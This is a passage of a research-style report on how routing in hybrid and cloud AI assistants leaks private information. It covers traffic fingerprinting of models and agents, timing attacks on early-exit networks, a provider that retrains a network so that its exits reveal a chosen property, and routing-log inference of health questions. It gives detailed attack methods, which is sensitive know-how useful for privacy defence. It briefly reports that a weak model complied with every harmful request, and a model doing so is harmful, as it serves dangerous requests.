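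They calculated 168 statistics from each recording, describing the sizes, timing, direction and order of the packets, without using network addresses. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on prompts that were not in the training data. It identified the right model 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 97.7 percent.

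The most useful statistics described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Burst statistics alone gave 94.2 percent accuracy, while the total amount of data and its direction gave only 30.2 percent. The server sends each new piece of text as a separate message, so the sizes of the messages and the gaps between them depend on how the model divides words into tokens, what it writes and how fast it runs.

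They may also depend on the software around the model. The smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for any one model, but it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. Two models that shared a base but differed in later training were still easy to tell apart, with 100 and 96.7 percent of their interactions correctly identified.

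Adding more candidate models reduced the attack's accuracy only slightly, from 98.5 percent with five models to 92.2 percent with twenty. A simpler classifier that used 35 statistics fell from 76 to 49 percent over the same range, so the attack needs a detailed recording of the packets to work well. Changes in how people use the models reduced accuracy more. Adding instructions before and after each prompt lowered it from 93.2 to 69.5 percent, and changing how randomly the models chose their words lowered it to between 75 and 89 percent.

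The partial-traffic tests covered only teams of AI agents, in which several copies of a model exchange messages to complete a task. The classifier had to identify which of ten types of task the team was doing, not which model it used. With traffic from one agent, accuracy was 66.5 percent when the agents communicated directly with each other and 78 percent when a central planner coordinated them. With traffic from up to four agents, it rose to about 84 and 86 percent, respectively. These tests measure the effect of missing whole connections, but not how well an observer could identify a model from the first second of a reply.

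In the earlier example of a separate model for self-harm, an observer who could tell the models apart by address was 79 percent sure that a request to that model was sensitive, and one who could not was only about 8 percent sure. If the models share an address but the observer can identify each by its traffic with 95 percent accuracy, he would assign about 32 of the example's 1,000 requests to the separate model. About 17 of those would be sensitive, so he could be about 54 percent sure that any one of them was.

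The 95 percent figure is optimistic for an attacker. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic in a laboratory, had their classifier choose from a known list of models, and assumed that the observer could tell exactly where each interaction began and ended. On a home network, other traffic would interfere, and a provider might update its models every few weeks, so the observer would have to keep collecting new examples. However, the observer would have few candidates to choose from if the assistant used only two or three cloud models.

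In the same recordings, reply traffic alone identified the correct prompt category 67.4 percent of the time when the model was known. Code generation and mathematics were the easiest to confuse, because both tend to produce long, step-by-step answers. The categories were types of task rather than subjects such as health or self-harm, and identifying the subject of a request from reply traffic is a different problem.

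### Fingerprinting agents

Assistants increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task in several steps and using other software along the way. Each step can add its own pause and burst of traffic. A web search might produce one burst while the agent retrieves pages and another while it writes a summary, whereas generating an image produces a long wait followed by a large transfer.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to identify 50 agents. They prompted each agent to perform its main function, divided the encrypted traffic into short time slices, and counted the packets and bytes in each. A neural network trained on these counts named the right agent 86.7 percent of the time and distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1 percent accuracy. When the researchers added agents that the network had never seen,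 performance declined, but the median F1 score stayed above 0.80. This score combines precision with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1.

The researchers then tried to infer people's jobs from the agents they used. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, the right occupational group was among the attack's top three guesses 73.9 percent of the time. There were twelve groups, so three random guesses would succeed 25 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 58.9 percent when they included all 923 occupations in their database. For 49 real people, it was 69.1 percent, based on which agents they preferred.

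Someone who uses a disease diagnosis agent every week could reveal a medical problem in the same way. But these agents were separate products, and the prompts deliberately triggered each one's distinctive features. If a phone assistant performs many kinds of task through one service, identifying the service doesn't reveal the type of task, so the observer would have to recognise it from the task's steps.

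Hybrid assistants may be especially exposed to traffic analysis because they tend to send complicated tasks to the cloud. If the cloud model needs something from the phone partway through a task, such as a calendar entry, its query and the phone's reply both cross the user's network. The number and spacing of these exchanges could then suggest what the user asked for, as well as show that the request left the device.

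### What private cloud services hide

Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute both protect escalated requests from the company that answers them. They use relays, which separate the user's network address from the content of the request, and attested servers, which prove what software they are running before they receive private data. In Apple's system, the phone itself checks this proof.

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones to examine how Apple handles cloud requests. A device first proves that it may use the service and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges that token for a batch of tokens, each meant to authorise a single request, using a cryptographic method that prevents Apple from linking them to the user. When a request needs the cloud, the device encrypts it for an Apple server and sends it with one of these tokens through a relay run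 by another company. The relay has access to the user's network address but not the contents of the request, and it hides the address from the server, which can read the request.

Google's service works similarly, with relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly. The table shows what each party can learn when both systems work as designed.

| Party | User's network address | Time and approximate size of the request | Content |
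|---|---|---|---|
| Home or office network, internet provider | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relay operator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple's or Google's servers | No | Yes | Yes, but the design prevents staff from reading it |

The relay operator sees as much of the escalation as the user's internet provider does, so it is an additional network observer. It also handles the service's traffic for many households.

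The separation also has weak points. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's single-request tokens carry a value that could let the server processing a request link it to others from the same device. They were also able to use one token between two and five times. Apple acknowledged their reports but changed only its documentation. For Google's service, Anderson and colleagues warn that Google and a relay operator could together identify who sent a request, most plausibly under a court order. Google might also do so without the relay operator by matching when a device asked for a token with when a request arrived.

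Google's method for keeping a user's requests unlinkable may help someone on her own network count them. Anderson and colleagues report that the phone has to renegotiate with a Google server whenever the user submits a new prompt. This prevents Google from connecting one prompt to the next, but it could also give each prompt a recognisable start in the encrypted traffic. Apple's phones collect tokens in batches, so they can skip that step for most requests. When they occasionally fetch more tokens, that traffic also passes through a relay, and an observer might mistake it for a request.

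Neither Apple nor Google describes a way to hide from the user's own network that the phone has connected to its cloud service. Their recent and planned changes concern what happens to a request after it reaches the cloud. When Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in June 2026, it said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the full set of protections there would arrive gradually during a summer preview. Its core requirements, including letting outsiders verify the software, stayed the same. Google told its auditors in 2025 that it planned to let outside experts inspect the proof that its servers provide.

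The information that such a connection reveals depends on how the assistant routes requests. In macOS 15.4, Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's writing tools proofread and rewrote text on the device but used the cloud to summarise it or turn it into a table. The software forwarded a request only when the local models could not handle that type of task. A connection therefore revealed more about the feature being used than about the subject of the text. The same version generated images locally, but according to Apple's September 2026 privacy notice, the image generator uses a server. An observer's list of what triggers a connection can therefore go out of date after an update. If the new Siri sends individual questions to the cloud because they are too complex, as SlashGear reports, the connection will depend more closely on what the user asked.

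Dittmar and colleagues studied the software and the model's answers, not the packets that a neighbour or internet provider would see. No published study appears to have recorded the encrypted traffic of a commercial hybrid assistant and tested how reliably an observer can tell when it sends a request to the cloud. Google's defence against the timing attack described in its audit is that many people use Private AI Compute at once, which makes it hard to match a request to a person, but a home network may have only one person using it.

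## Experiments on neural networks split between a device and a server

Researchers have tested attacks on neural networks that run partly on a small device and partly on a server, which are similar to hybrid assistants but simpler. The device finishes easy inputs itself and sends hard ones to the server, so its traffic depends on what the input contains. Most of these networks sort images or sensor readings into a few categories, and none of the experiments involved a phone assistant.

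### How a split network decides to use the server

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In a split network, the device computes the first layers and the server computes the rest. Engineers can spare the server some work by attaching a small classifier to the device's last layer. The classifier estimates the probability of each possible answer, and the device then applies a rule:

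answer on the device if the highest probability ≥ τ, and otherwise send the intermediate results to the server.

Stopping partway like this is called an early exit, and τ is the confidence threshold. Like RouteLLM's rule, this one compares a score with a threshold.

An early exit saves energy because sending data by radio uses far more than a small calculation. Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann (2023) measured the difference in *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks*, using a low-power microcontroller with a Bluetooth connection. Answering on the device took about 0.06 millijoules, and sending the intermediate results took about 33, more than 500 times as much.

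Encryption hides the intermediate results but not the fact that the device sent them. In the simplest design, the device sends them only if it doesn't exit early, so an observer can tell from the traffic whether the server was needed. In another design, SPINN, the device can send the results before reaching its own exit, which saves time if the server is needed. If the device's own prediction is then confident enough, it sends a second message telling the server to stop, and that message reveals the early exit. A hybrid assistant that contacted the cloud for every request and cancelled the unnecessary ones would have the same problem, unless a cancelled request looked like a completed one.

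### Why one threshold treats categories differently

Kannan and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises spoken commands. It exited early 61.61 percent of the time when it predicted "on", but only 33.44 percent of the time when it predicted "off". Nobody had trained it to treat the words differently. Its average confidence was 0.83 for "on" and 0.76 for "off", so "on" more often passed the confidence threshold, which was the same for both words.

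About 67 percent of "off" predictions and 38 percent of "on" predictions reached the server. A transmission therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of "off", and the AUC for telling the two words apart from one decision is 0.64. This is a weak clue, but it came from a rule based only on confidence. Kannan and colleagues found uneven exit rates in every task they examined.

### Recovering predictions from a series of exits

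The attacker in these experiments is passive. He can record the encrypted traffic between the device and the server, but has no access to the device and cannot read the messages. He knows how often the device takes a reading, which categories the network can predict and how the exit rule works. He tries to learn the network's prediction, whether or not it is correct.

One yes-or-no decision cannot separate ten categories, but an attacker can combine several decisions in a row as evidence about the same activity. Sensor readings usually come in runs, since someone who is walking now will probably still be walking a second later. Ten decisions can form 1,024 patterns. In the "on" and "off" example, suppose that ten predictions of the same word include seven transmissions, which is about the average for "off". If the decisions are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of "off"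 is about 7.5.

Kannan and colleagues tested this on ten standard tasks, including recognising physical activities, spoken commands, traffic signs, handwriting and adulterated food. The test data had no natural order, so they arranged the examples in blocks of ten, with eight from one category and two from any category. They then used a classifier made of 100 decision trees to guess the network's most frequent prediction in each block from the number of early exits.

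An attacker with a copy of the network and its training data guessed correctly 1.85 times as often, on average, as against a network that chose its exits at random. This is a worst case, because for each task the researchers tried 21 settings of the exit rate and reported the one that leaked the most.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. In the food test, which had two categories, the attacker could identify the most frequent prediction in every block. In an image task with 100 categories, the attacker was rarely right but ranked the correct category about 36th on average, compared with 48th when the exits were random.

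The attack worked better on runs of similar inputs but did not require them. In one activity-recognition test with the readings in random order, the attacker identified 37 percent of individual predictions, about twice the rate for random exits. When each block contained very similar readings, the attacker identified the most frequent prediction in 42 percent of blocks.

An attacker without a copy of the network can train a substitute on a related task. Over five pairings of target and substitute, the attacker's success rate averaged 1.56 times the random rate. One substitute was trained on recordings of spoken digits, while its target recognized handwritten ones. With this substitute, the attacker identified the digit in 20 percent of blocks, compared with 27 percent with a copy of the target and 13 percent when the exits were random. The two networks exited early at similar rates for some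 digits, such as zero and seven, but not for six.

Someone attacking a phone assistant would probably be closer to having the copy, because he can test the same software on his own phone, although he may not have its training data.

Kannan and colleagues also ran the whole attack on real hardware. A microcontroller classified one motion reading per second. When it needed the server, it encrypted its intermediate results and sent them over Bluetooth. The attacker received a recording of the packets, with 5 percent removed to imitate a poor connection. Because the readings came at a fixed rate, the attacker could count the early exits from the length of each gap between transmissions. The attacker then identified the most frequent activity in 52 percent of blocks, compared with 12 percent when the exits were random. With only 50 blocks, the margin of error on the 52 percent is about 14 percentage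 points, which is too small to explain the difference.

Setting a separate threshold for each category and adding guided randomness to the exits each reduced the leak. The section on disguising escalations covers both defences.

Networks with more exits leaked more in simulation. On four tasks, the attacker's advantage over random exits rose from 2.20 times with two exits to 2.79 times with four. These figures assume the attacker can tell which exit the network used, but traffic reveals only whether the input left the device. To distinguish exits on the same machine, the attacker would need another clue, such as the time taken.

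### Response time as the only clue

In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) studied networks that run entirely on a server. Every request leaves the user's device, so the presence of traffic reveals nothing. The attacker, another customer of the same service on the victim's local network, knows when the victim submits an image and measures how long the encrypted reply takes.

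To prepare, the attacker sends the service many images whose categories he knows and records the response times. He then trains a small neural network to predict the category from the time alone. The researchers also grouped the response times to see whether some revealed more than others.

The experiments covered six kinds of network that vary their computation with the input. Some have early exits, and some skip layers. Cascades are the closest to a hybrid assistant. They run a smaller network first and continue to larger ones if its confidence is low. The test images showed everyday objects, faces from three age groups, and equal numbers of benign and malignant skin moles.

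Using only response times from a cascade called RANet, the attacker correctly classified 72 percent of the mole images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 95 percent for the 23 percent of images in the most revealing group. Against ordinary networks, which do the same computation for every image, the attacker did no better than guessing.

The fast replies went mostly to benign moles, so the attacker was most confident when guessing that a mole was benign. For the slower replies, which included nearly all the malignant moles, the attacker was right only 62 to 66 percent of the time, so the more harmful inference, that a mole was malignant, was much less certain. Benign moles were easier to classify for all four early-exit and cascade networks, which suggests that the pattern comes from the images as well as the design of the network.

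The paper's largest effect came from BlockDrop, a network that chooses which layers to run for each image. For images in one group of response times, the attacker picked the correct one of ten categories 98.94 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. But that group held only 4.8 percent of the images, and the attacker's accuracy across all images was about 26 percent. With 20 broader categories, overall accuracy against the six networks was between 5.1 and 7.3 percent, slightly above the 5 percent expected from guessing.

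The confidence threshold strongly affected how much a fast reply revealed. The table shows the results for MSDNet, another cascade, on the mole images.

| Early-exit rule | Images in the fastest group | Correct guesses in that group | Correct guesses overall | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.7% | 100% | 73% | 87.0% |
| Balanced | 21% | 89% | 68% | 86.8% |
| Relaxed | 49% | 67% | 64% | 83.3% |

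With a strict rule, only the clearest cases exit early, and in this test they all belonged to one category. With a relaxed rule, about half of the images exit early and the category is harder to guess. Similarly, in the earlier calculation for safety-driven routing, an escalation revealed more as ordinary escalations became rarer.

Akinsanya and Brennan repeated the attack over the internet, with a server about 700 miles away. With RANet, the attacker's overall success rate on the mole images fell only from 72 to 69 percent. The success rate for BlockDrop's most revealing group fell more, from 99 to 76 percent. The researchers built their timing profile by averaging ten measurements of each image to reduce noise. An eavesdropper normally gets only one measurement of a victim's request, so a real attack could be less accurate.

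### Exits that an attacker has manipulated

The leak described so far is an accident of the network's design. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, examined what happens if a dishonest cloud provider creates it on purpose. The provider supplies both the network and the servers. A secure area of the processor prevents it from seeing the customer's images or the answers, but it can still measure how long each request takes.

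Before offering the network to customers, the provider chooses a sensitive property, such as whether a face belongs to a white man, and retrains the network so that images with this property tend to leave at one chosen exit. At that exit, the training rewards confident answers for images with the property and uncertain answers for the rest. At earlier exits it does the opposite, so that images with the property do not leave too soon. The network still performs its advertised task, and customers have little reason to suspect anything.

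The researchers tested the attack on ten properties across four image datasets, using networks with four to six exits. On average, 79 percent of the images at the chosen exit had the property, and 71 percent of all images with the property exited there. The average F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative that did not alter the network. Accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1.3 percentage points in every case. The attack was weaker for subtypes of breast tumour, where fewer than half of the images at the chosen exit had the property.

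Retraining made the network leak much more about whether an image showed a white man, a property unrelated to its original task. Before retraining, an attack based on Kannan and colleagues' method found 16 percent of the images of white men and was right 36 percent of the time when it flagged one. After retraining, the provider found 79 percent and was right 96 percent of the time. In the terms used for routing, p was then about 79 percent and q about 0.5 percent.

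With six exits, the provider used response time to identify the right one more than 99 percent of the time, both on a graphics processor and inside the secure area. Response times for neighbouring exits differed by at least 0.26 milliseconds on the graphics processor and 1.04 milliseconds in the secure area. But the provider measured these times at the server. On Akinsanya and Brennan's local network, the round trip alone varied between 0.54 and 1.85 milliseconds, so someone outside the data centre would find it much harder to tell the exits apart.

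The attack also worked, though less well, when the provider supplied only the basic network and customers added the exits themselves. Tian and colleagues did not test assistants, but a company that builds one on another firm's local model could face a similar risk, because the supplier might train the model to be unsure about a chosen subject and so trigger escalations.

A safety-driven router produces the same kind of signal openly and for a good reason, so an observer can use it without altering anything.

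### Models that write a reply together

Some newer systems split the work within a single reply. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, studied a design in which private information, such as a medical note, stays on the device. The small model reads the note and the user's question, while the cloud model sees only the question and the reply written so far. For each new token, both models estimate the probability of every possible choice, and the system mixes the estimates:

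combined probability = α × cloud model's probability + (1 − α) × device model's probability

In the experiments α was 0.3, so the device's model had more influence. The mixing can happen in the cloud, with the device uploading its probabilities for each token, or on the device, with the cloud sending its probabilities down and the device returning the token it has chosen. On a set of medical questions, the two models together got 59.6 percent correct, compared with 44.5 percent for the better of the two alone.

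The cloud could also infer much of the note. The researchers marked the phrases in the private text that were needed to answer each of the 1,000 medical questions, such as "respiratory depression". They then checked the 100 most probable tokens at each step, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000. These lists contained 56.6 percent of the tokens in the marked phrases when the device uploaded its probabilities. When the device sent only its chosen tokens, the cloud model's own lists contained 43.0 percent, because each token of the reply gave a further hint about the note.

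The researchers next asked the cloud model to reconstruct the private text from the question and these lists. It recovered 41.1 percent of the words when the device had uploaded its probabilities and 39.2 percent when the device had sent only tokens. Some of these words may not have leaked from the note. The question already suggests the subject, and the lists together can contain thousands of tokens, so a few relevant words would probably appear anyway.

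Zhang and colleagues reduced the exposure with a filter that checks, for each token, whether sharing a probability helps the answer enough to justify the risk. When the device uploaded probabilities, the filter cut the share of exposed tokens by about three quarters with almost no loss of accuracy. When the device sent chosen tokens instead, the share fell only from 43.0 to 40.4 percent, because the cloud still needs each token to continue the reply.

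The observer in this audit is the cloud provider, which can decrypt what the device sends. A neighbour or internet provider sees only encrypted messages, so they could not run the same attack. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) also treats the server as the observer and examines what the server can reconstruct when a phone computes only the first part of a language model.

A network observer might still learn something from the timing of these exchanges. In the system that Zhang and colleagues audited, the device and the cloud communicate for every token, so the traffic shows roughly how long the reply is, but there is no routing decision for it to reveal. If a system consulted the cloud only for difficult tokens, each reply would involve a series of escalations, and their pattern could depend on the text.

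### How far the results apply to language assistants

Kannan and colleagues' experiments make it likely that difficulty-based routing leaks information in a hybrid assistant too. If a small model is less confident about one subject than another, a single threshold will send more messages about that subject to the cloud, even if the developer never considered sensitivity. Results for images and spoken commands cannot show how large the difference would be for health or self-harm.

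The success rates in these experiments also need adjusting for how rare sensitive messages are. Half of the mole images were malignant, and each property in Tian and colleagues' experiments applied to between about 7 and 19 percent of the images. If only 2 percent of messages concern a sensitive subject, one escalation with a likelihood ratio of 1.7, the ratio for "off" against "on", would raise the observer's estimate to only about 3.4 percent. However, an observer may not need to identify one subject among hundreds. A partner who wants to know only whether a message was about self-harm has just two categories to distinguish, and the split networks leaked most when there were few categories.

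A conversation is somewhat like a series of sensor readings, because people often ask several questions about the same worry. If the router assesses each message separately, the observer gets another clue about the subject from each decision.

The biggest difference from a phone assistant is timing. The microcontroller takes readings at regular intervals, so the attacker can count the early exits between transmissions. A phone user sends messages at irregular times, so a gap may only mean that the user asked nothing. The 52 percent result therefore corresponds most closely to the case of an attacker who can see the user typing, or an administrator with a full log.

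Timing is also harder to interpret for a language model. An image classifier returns a short answer, so its response time depends mainly on how much computation it did, whereas a language model's response time also depends on the length of the reply and how busy the server is. But escalating a request can change the delay by much more than the fractions of a millisecond between two exits.

There is early evidence that routing inside language models can leak information. Chen cites work on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks revealed features of the prompt to someone monitoring the hardware, which a network observer cannot monitor. The best measurements of routing between whole language models come from routers tested on real chat logs.

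## Experiments on model routers and real chat logs

Chen's October 2026 preprint is the closest published measurement of routing decisions as a privacy leak. Chen ran three existing routers over 1.7 million messages people had sent to chatbots, recorded where each router would have sent them, and tested whether sensitive messages took different paths from ordinary ones. Both the strong and weak models are remote, so every message leaves the user's device. The observer reads a company's routing logs, not network packets.

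### Who can read a routing log

Chen surveyed eleven gateways and cloud platforms and found at least six that can still record both the caller and the chosen model after a company turns off content logging. OpenRouter, LiteLLM and Portkey do this by default. Kong and AWS can do it after setup, while Cloudflare and Helicone leave out the caller unless the company changes the settings.

A security team may see who called which model and when, and AWS's standard activity history keeps these records for 90 days by default. Finance staff usually get totals by model and by hour or day, which some platforms also break down by person. The gateway's vendor, and any monitoring company it passes data to, can receive a record of each request even in the platform's privacy mode.

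An employer who controls the gateway could turn on content logging and read the messages. Finance staff and outside monitoring companies cannot change that setting, and neither can someone who steals the records or obtains them through a court. If it is off, they would have to infer what the messages said from metadata. Moberg, in *Understand your AI usage*, a guide to OpenRouter's dashboard, explains that turning logging on later does not bring back the text of past requests, so even an administrator has only the metadata for anything an employee asked before then.

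Colleagues can sometimes see the records too. According to OpenRouter's *Organization Management*, every member of an organisation can see the model, cost and timing of all members' requests, which the company lists as a known limitation. The dashboard that Moberg describes breaks usage down by user and model, and clicking on a chart opens the individual requests behind it. Most of this data goes back about a year, and OpenRouter doesn't offer to delete activity logs.

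### Running routers over old conversations

Chen used two public collections of chats. WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that people shared in return for free access. It supplied 982,067 English messages from 97,742 users, who are identified by a scrambled form of their network address. LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected in 2023, supplied the opening messages of about 754,000 conversations but has no user identifiers. Chen explored one third of the LMSYS messages first and held back the rest to check the findings.

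Two of the routers balance quality against cost. One is the version of RouteLLM that Ong and colleagues built on BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. The other is notdiamond-0001, an open router from the company Not Diamond, which chooses between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both choose a model based only on the message's text, before any model has answered. The third router, from the vLLM Semantic Router project, sorts messages by subject, and Chen treated its "health" label as the routing decision.

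Chen set the thresholds of the two cost routers so that half of ordinary messages would go to the strong model. Chen identified messages about harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence using the OpenAI moderation flags that come with the LMSYS data. Nobody checked those flags, because Chen chose not to have anyone read the flagged messages. WildChat and LMSYS have no medical flags, so Chen had language models label the medical messages.

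Chen pre-registered most of the main tests, writing down the predictions and pass marks before running them. The dates come from Chen's private repository, so outsiders can't verify them, but the paper reports every main test that failed.

### Comparing messages of the same length

RouteLLM would have sent 80 percent of sexual messages to the strong model, compared with 50 percent of ordinary ones. Most of that difference comes from length, since ordinary messages as long as the sexual ones would have gone to the strong model about 70 percent of the time. The log already contains the token count, so an observer could use length without knowing which model answered. Chen therefore compares sensitive messages with ordinary ones of the same length to isolate what the routing decision adds.

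The resulting measure is the length-matched gap. Chen divides a category's messages into ten equal groups by token count and finds the share of ordinary messages in each length range that go to the strong model. The gap is then

gap = p − (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₁₀q₁₀)

where p is the share of the category's messages that go to the strong model, qₖ is the share of ordinary messages in length range k that do, and wₖ is the share of the category's messages in that range, about a tenth. A gap of −0.2 means that the category reaches the strong model 20 percentage points less often than ordinary messages of the same length.

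The table shows the results at the 50 percent setting. The medical row uses WildChat and the others use all the held-back LMSYS messages.

| Category | RouteLLM, share sent to strong model | Same for ordinary messages of equal length | RouteLLM gap | notdiamond-0001 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 18.7% | 50.3% | −0.316 | −0.276 |
| Self-harm | 29.7% | 53.5% | −0.238 | −0.097 |
| Medical | 19.2% | 52.3% | −0.331 | −0.154 |
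| Sexual | 80.3% | 70.1% | +0.102 | −0.054 |
| Violence | 73.5% | 66.4% | +0.071 | −0.054 |

RouteLLM sends sexual and violent messages to the strong model more often than comparable messages, while notdiamond-0001 sends them there less often. Chen had predicted a gap of less than 0.10 for sexual messages with RouteLLM, and the result was just above that. Since sensitive messages are not routed in the same direction by every router, an observer has to learn how the particular router handles them.

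The harassment and self-harm gaps are probably overstated, because people repeatedly paste the same prompts into chatbots. Of the held-back harassment messages, 61 percent repeated a prompt that Chen had already seen while exploring the data. On prompts that appeared only in the held-back data, RouteLLM's gap shrank to −0.193 for harassment and −0.186 for self-harm. Chen made this comparison after seeing the first results, but both gaps passed the original test, and he treats them as the more reliable estimates. The self-harm estimate is based on only 164 different prompts. For notdiamond-0001, the self-harm gap shrank to −0.028, which could easily be chance.

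Repeated prompts hardly affect the medical gap, which is −0.312 when each prompt counts once. The medical labels, however, missed Chen's requirement that at least 85 percent of the messages labelled medical really be medical. The figure was 75 percent on LMSYS, where Chen checked 150 messages by hand, and 70 percent on WildChat, where an AI coding assistant supplied the reference answers. The assistant was given only the start of each message and was not blind to the result Chen hoped to find. Chen therefore calls every medical result exploratory. The same router's medical gap on LMSYS was about half as large, at −0.162, and simulations of labelling errors gave a range of −0.10 to −0.23 for its true value. The direction of the gap looks fairly reliable, but its size remains uncertain.

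A single routing decision is weak evidence of what a message is about. About 5.5 in 10,000 of the held-out LMSYS messages were flagged for self-harm, close to OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. Based on the routing rates for unseen prompts, this probability rises to about 7.7 in 10,000 if RouteLLM chose the weak model. Medical messages made up 3.3 percent of the WildChat sample, and the probability that a message is medical rises to about 5.4 percent if RouteLLM chose the weak model and falls to about 1.2 percent if it chose the strong one.

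The routing decision also overlaps with what message length already reveals. Token counts alone separated harassment and sexual messages from ordinary ones with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75, and adding RouteLLM's decision improved these by only about 0.01. The decision added more where length was less informative, about 0.05 for self-harm messages and 0.11 for medical ones. Chen withdrew an early estimate of 0.18 for harassment after finding that the model of message length was too simple.

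All of these gaps depend on the threshold. RouteLLM's medical gap was largest, at −0.35, when 55 to 60 percent of ordinary messages went to the strong model, and shrank to −0.14 when only 20 percent did. But a choice of the strong model revealed more at the 20 percent setting than at the 50 percent setting. It cut the odds that a message was medical to about 31 percent of their previous value, compared with 37 percent. When 80 percent of ordinary messages went to the strong model, notdiamond-0001's gap reversed, and it sent harassment there more often than comparable messages.

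### Why a router built to save money separates topics

Neither cost router has a rule about self-harm or medicine. Their designers wanted them to spend money on the strong model only where it would give a better answer. A router that did this perfectly would still leak a little about a query's subject, because the strong model's advantage is larger on some subjects than on others. The question is how much of the measured gap comes from real differences in answer quality.

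Chen tested this with RouterBench, a set of 36,497 exam-style and other benchmark prompts with scores for how well each model answered. An ideal router, or "oracle", can use these scores to send the strong model exactly the prompts where that model helps most. Chen gave the oracle the same number of strong-model calls as each real router and compared their length-matched gaps on four groups of sensitive exam subjects.

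| Exam subjects | RouteLLM | Its oracle | notdiamond-0001 | Its oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −0.241 | −0.079 | −0.294 | −0.011 |
| Psychology | −0.422 | −0.085 | −0.128 | −0.023 |
| Human sexuality | −0.357 | −0.043 | −0.338 | −0.059 |
| Law | −0.407 | −0.106 | −0.328 | −0.012 |

The oracles also sent these subjects to the weak model a little more often. In RouteLLM's pairing of GPT-4 with Mixtral, the strong model's advantage was 5 to 12 percentage points smaller on them. But the actual routers separated the subjects far more than that difference could justify. RouteLLM gained no accuracy from this: it got 64.0 percent of the prompts right, 1.3 points worse than choosing at random with the same number of strong-model calls, while its oracle scored 82.1 percent. The notdiamond-0001 router beat random choice by 1.1 points.

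An oracle requires the answers in advance, so no product could use one. Chen also added the comparison after seeing the routers' gaps, and exam questions about psychology differ from a message in which someone describes her own depression. Still, the comparison is good evidence that these routers leak far more than they need to in order to save money.

The most likely reason is that a router can recognise a topic much more easily than it can judge difficulty. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested routers on simple tasks that the weak model could do as well as the strong one. RouteLLM's BERT router still sent all the simple coding tasks and 98 percent of the simple arithmetic to the strong model. In a related test on another RouteLLM router, adding mathematical or coding keywords to a writing or role-play request nearly always switched it from the weak model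 to the strong one.

The same BERT router sent only 8 percent of 50 harmful requests, such as requests for hacking instructions, to the strong model. Kassem and colleagues traced a similar result in another RouteLLM router to its training data, where the most similar examples favoured the weak model. They didn't examine why those examples favoured it. RouteLLM learned from users' votes, and users who asked for something harmful may have preferred a weak model that complied to a strong one that refused. Their votes would then have trained the router to send this sensitive category of requests to the weak model.

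Sending harmful requests to the weak model is also bad for safety. In the tests, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all those without a jailbreak. A developer who noticed this might add a rule that sends harmful requests to the strong model, which would reverse the direction of the leak without removing it.

Kassem and colleagues also tested the router on 200 WildChat messages that contained private details, including healthcare information and job applications, and it split them fairly evenly between the two models. The router seems to respond to the type of task or subject rather than to whether a message reveals something about its author.

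Newer routers behave similarly. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that current routers tend to learn which models are generally strong instead of which model will answer a particular question correctly. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations on questions from 17 benchmarks. Most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to one model, regardless of difficulty. The strength of the chosen model was at best weakly related to the question's difficulty.

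Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring routers, which measures accuracy against cost, rewards them for recognising where a question came from. The strong model improves accuracy mainly on moderately hard questions, since both models succeed on easy questions and tend to fail on the hardest. Because sending the hardest questions to the strong model gains little, learning to judge difficulty improves a router's score less than one might expect. If the mathematics questions in its training data are mostly hard, a router learns to send all mathematics to the strong model, including simple arithmetic.

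Their study did not cover sensitive subjects or privacy, so it doesn't show that commercial routers leak whether a message is about health. But a router that sorts questions by source will often sort them by subject too, and it may separate health questions from the rest.

### Identifying people who often ask about health

An employer is more likely to watch employees for months than to study a single message. Chen tested this kind of long-term monitoring on WildChat users who had sent at least ten messages, comparing frequent medical askers, for whom at least a fifth of messages were medical, with users who had asked no medical questions. The attacker learned each group's typical routing rates from half of the users, then tried to tell the groups apart in the other half using each user's first 20 routing decisions.

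Simply counting how often RouteLLM sent a user's messages to the strong model gave an AUC of 0.707, below the pass mark of 0.75 that Chen had set in advance. An earlier round with different labels had narrowly passed at 0.7515, but Chen concluded that this was the upper end of random variation. When Chen used later messages to identify frequent askers, so that the attacker wasn't tested on the same messages that defined the groups, the AUC was 0.69. The notdiamond-0001 router gave 0.66.

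These results are modest, but they come from the routing decisions and not from message length, which alone gave an AUC of only 0.54. They also don't require a detailed log, since the 0.707 comes from a single total per user, a figure a finance department might have. In a related test, a full log of each decision and its token count improved the AUC by only about 0.02. A rough version of the user's total bill, which left out the cost of replies, gave 0.65.

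The subject router did much better, with an AUC of 0.92 after 20 decisions and nearly 0.80 after five. The 0.92 is probably too high, because Chen used the same router's labels to help choose which messages the language models would check for medical content. Medical messages that the router missed were therefore less likely to be counted as medical. The router also gave the health label to about a quarter of the LMSYS opening messages flagged for sexual content or harassment, so an employer who relied on its labels could mistake other private messages for medical ones.

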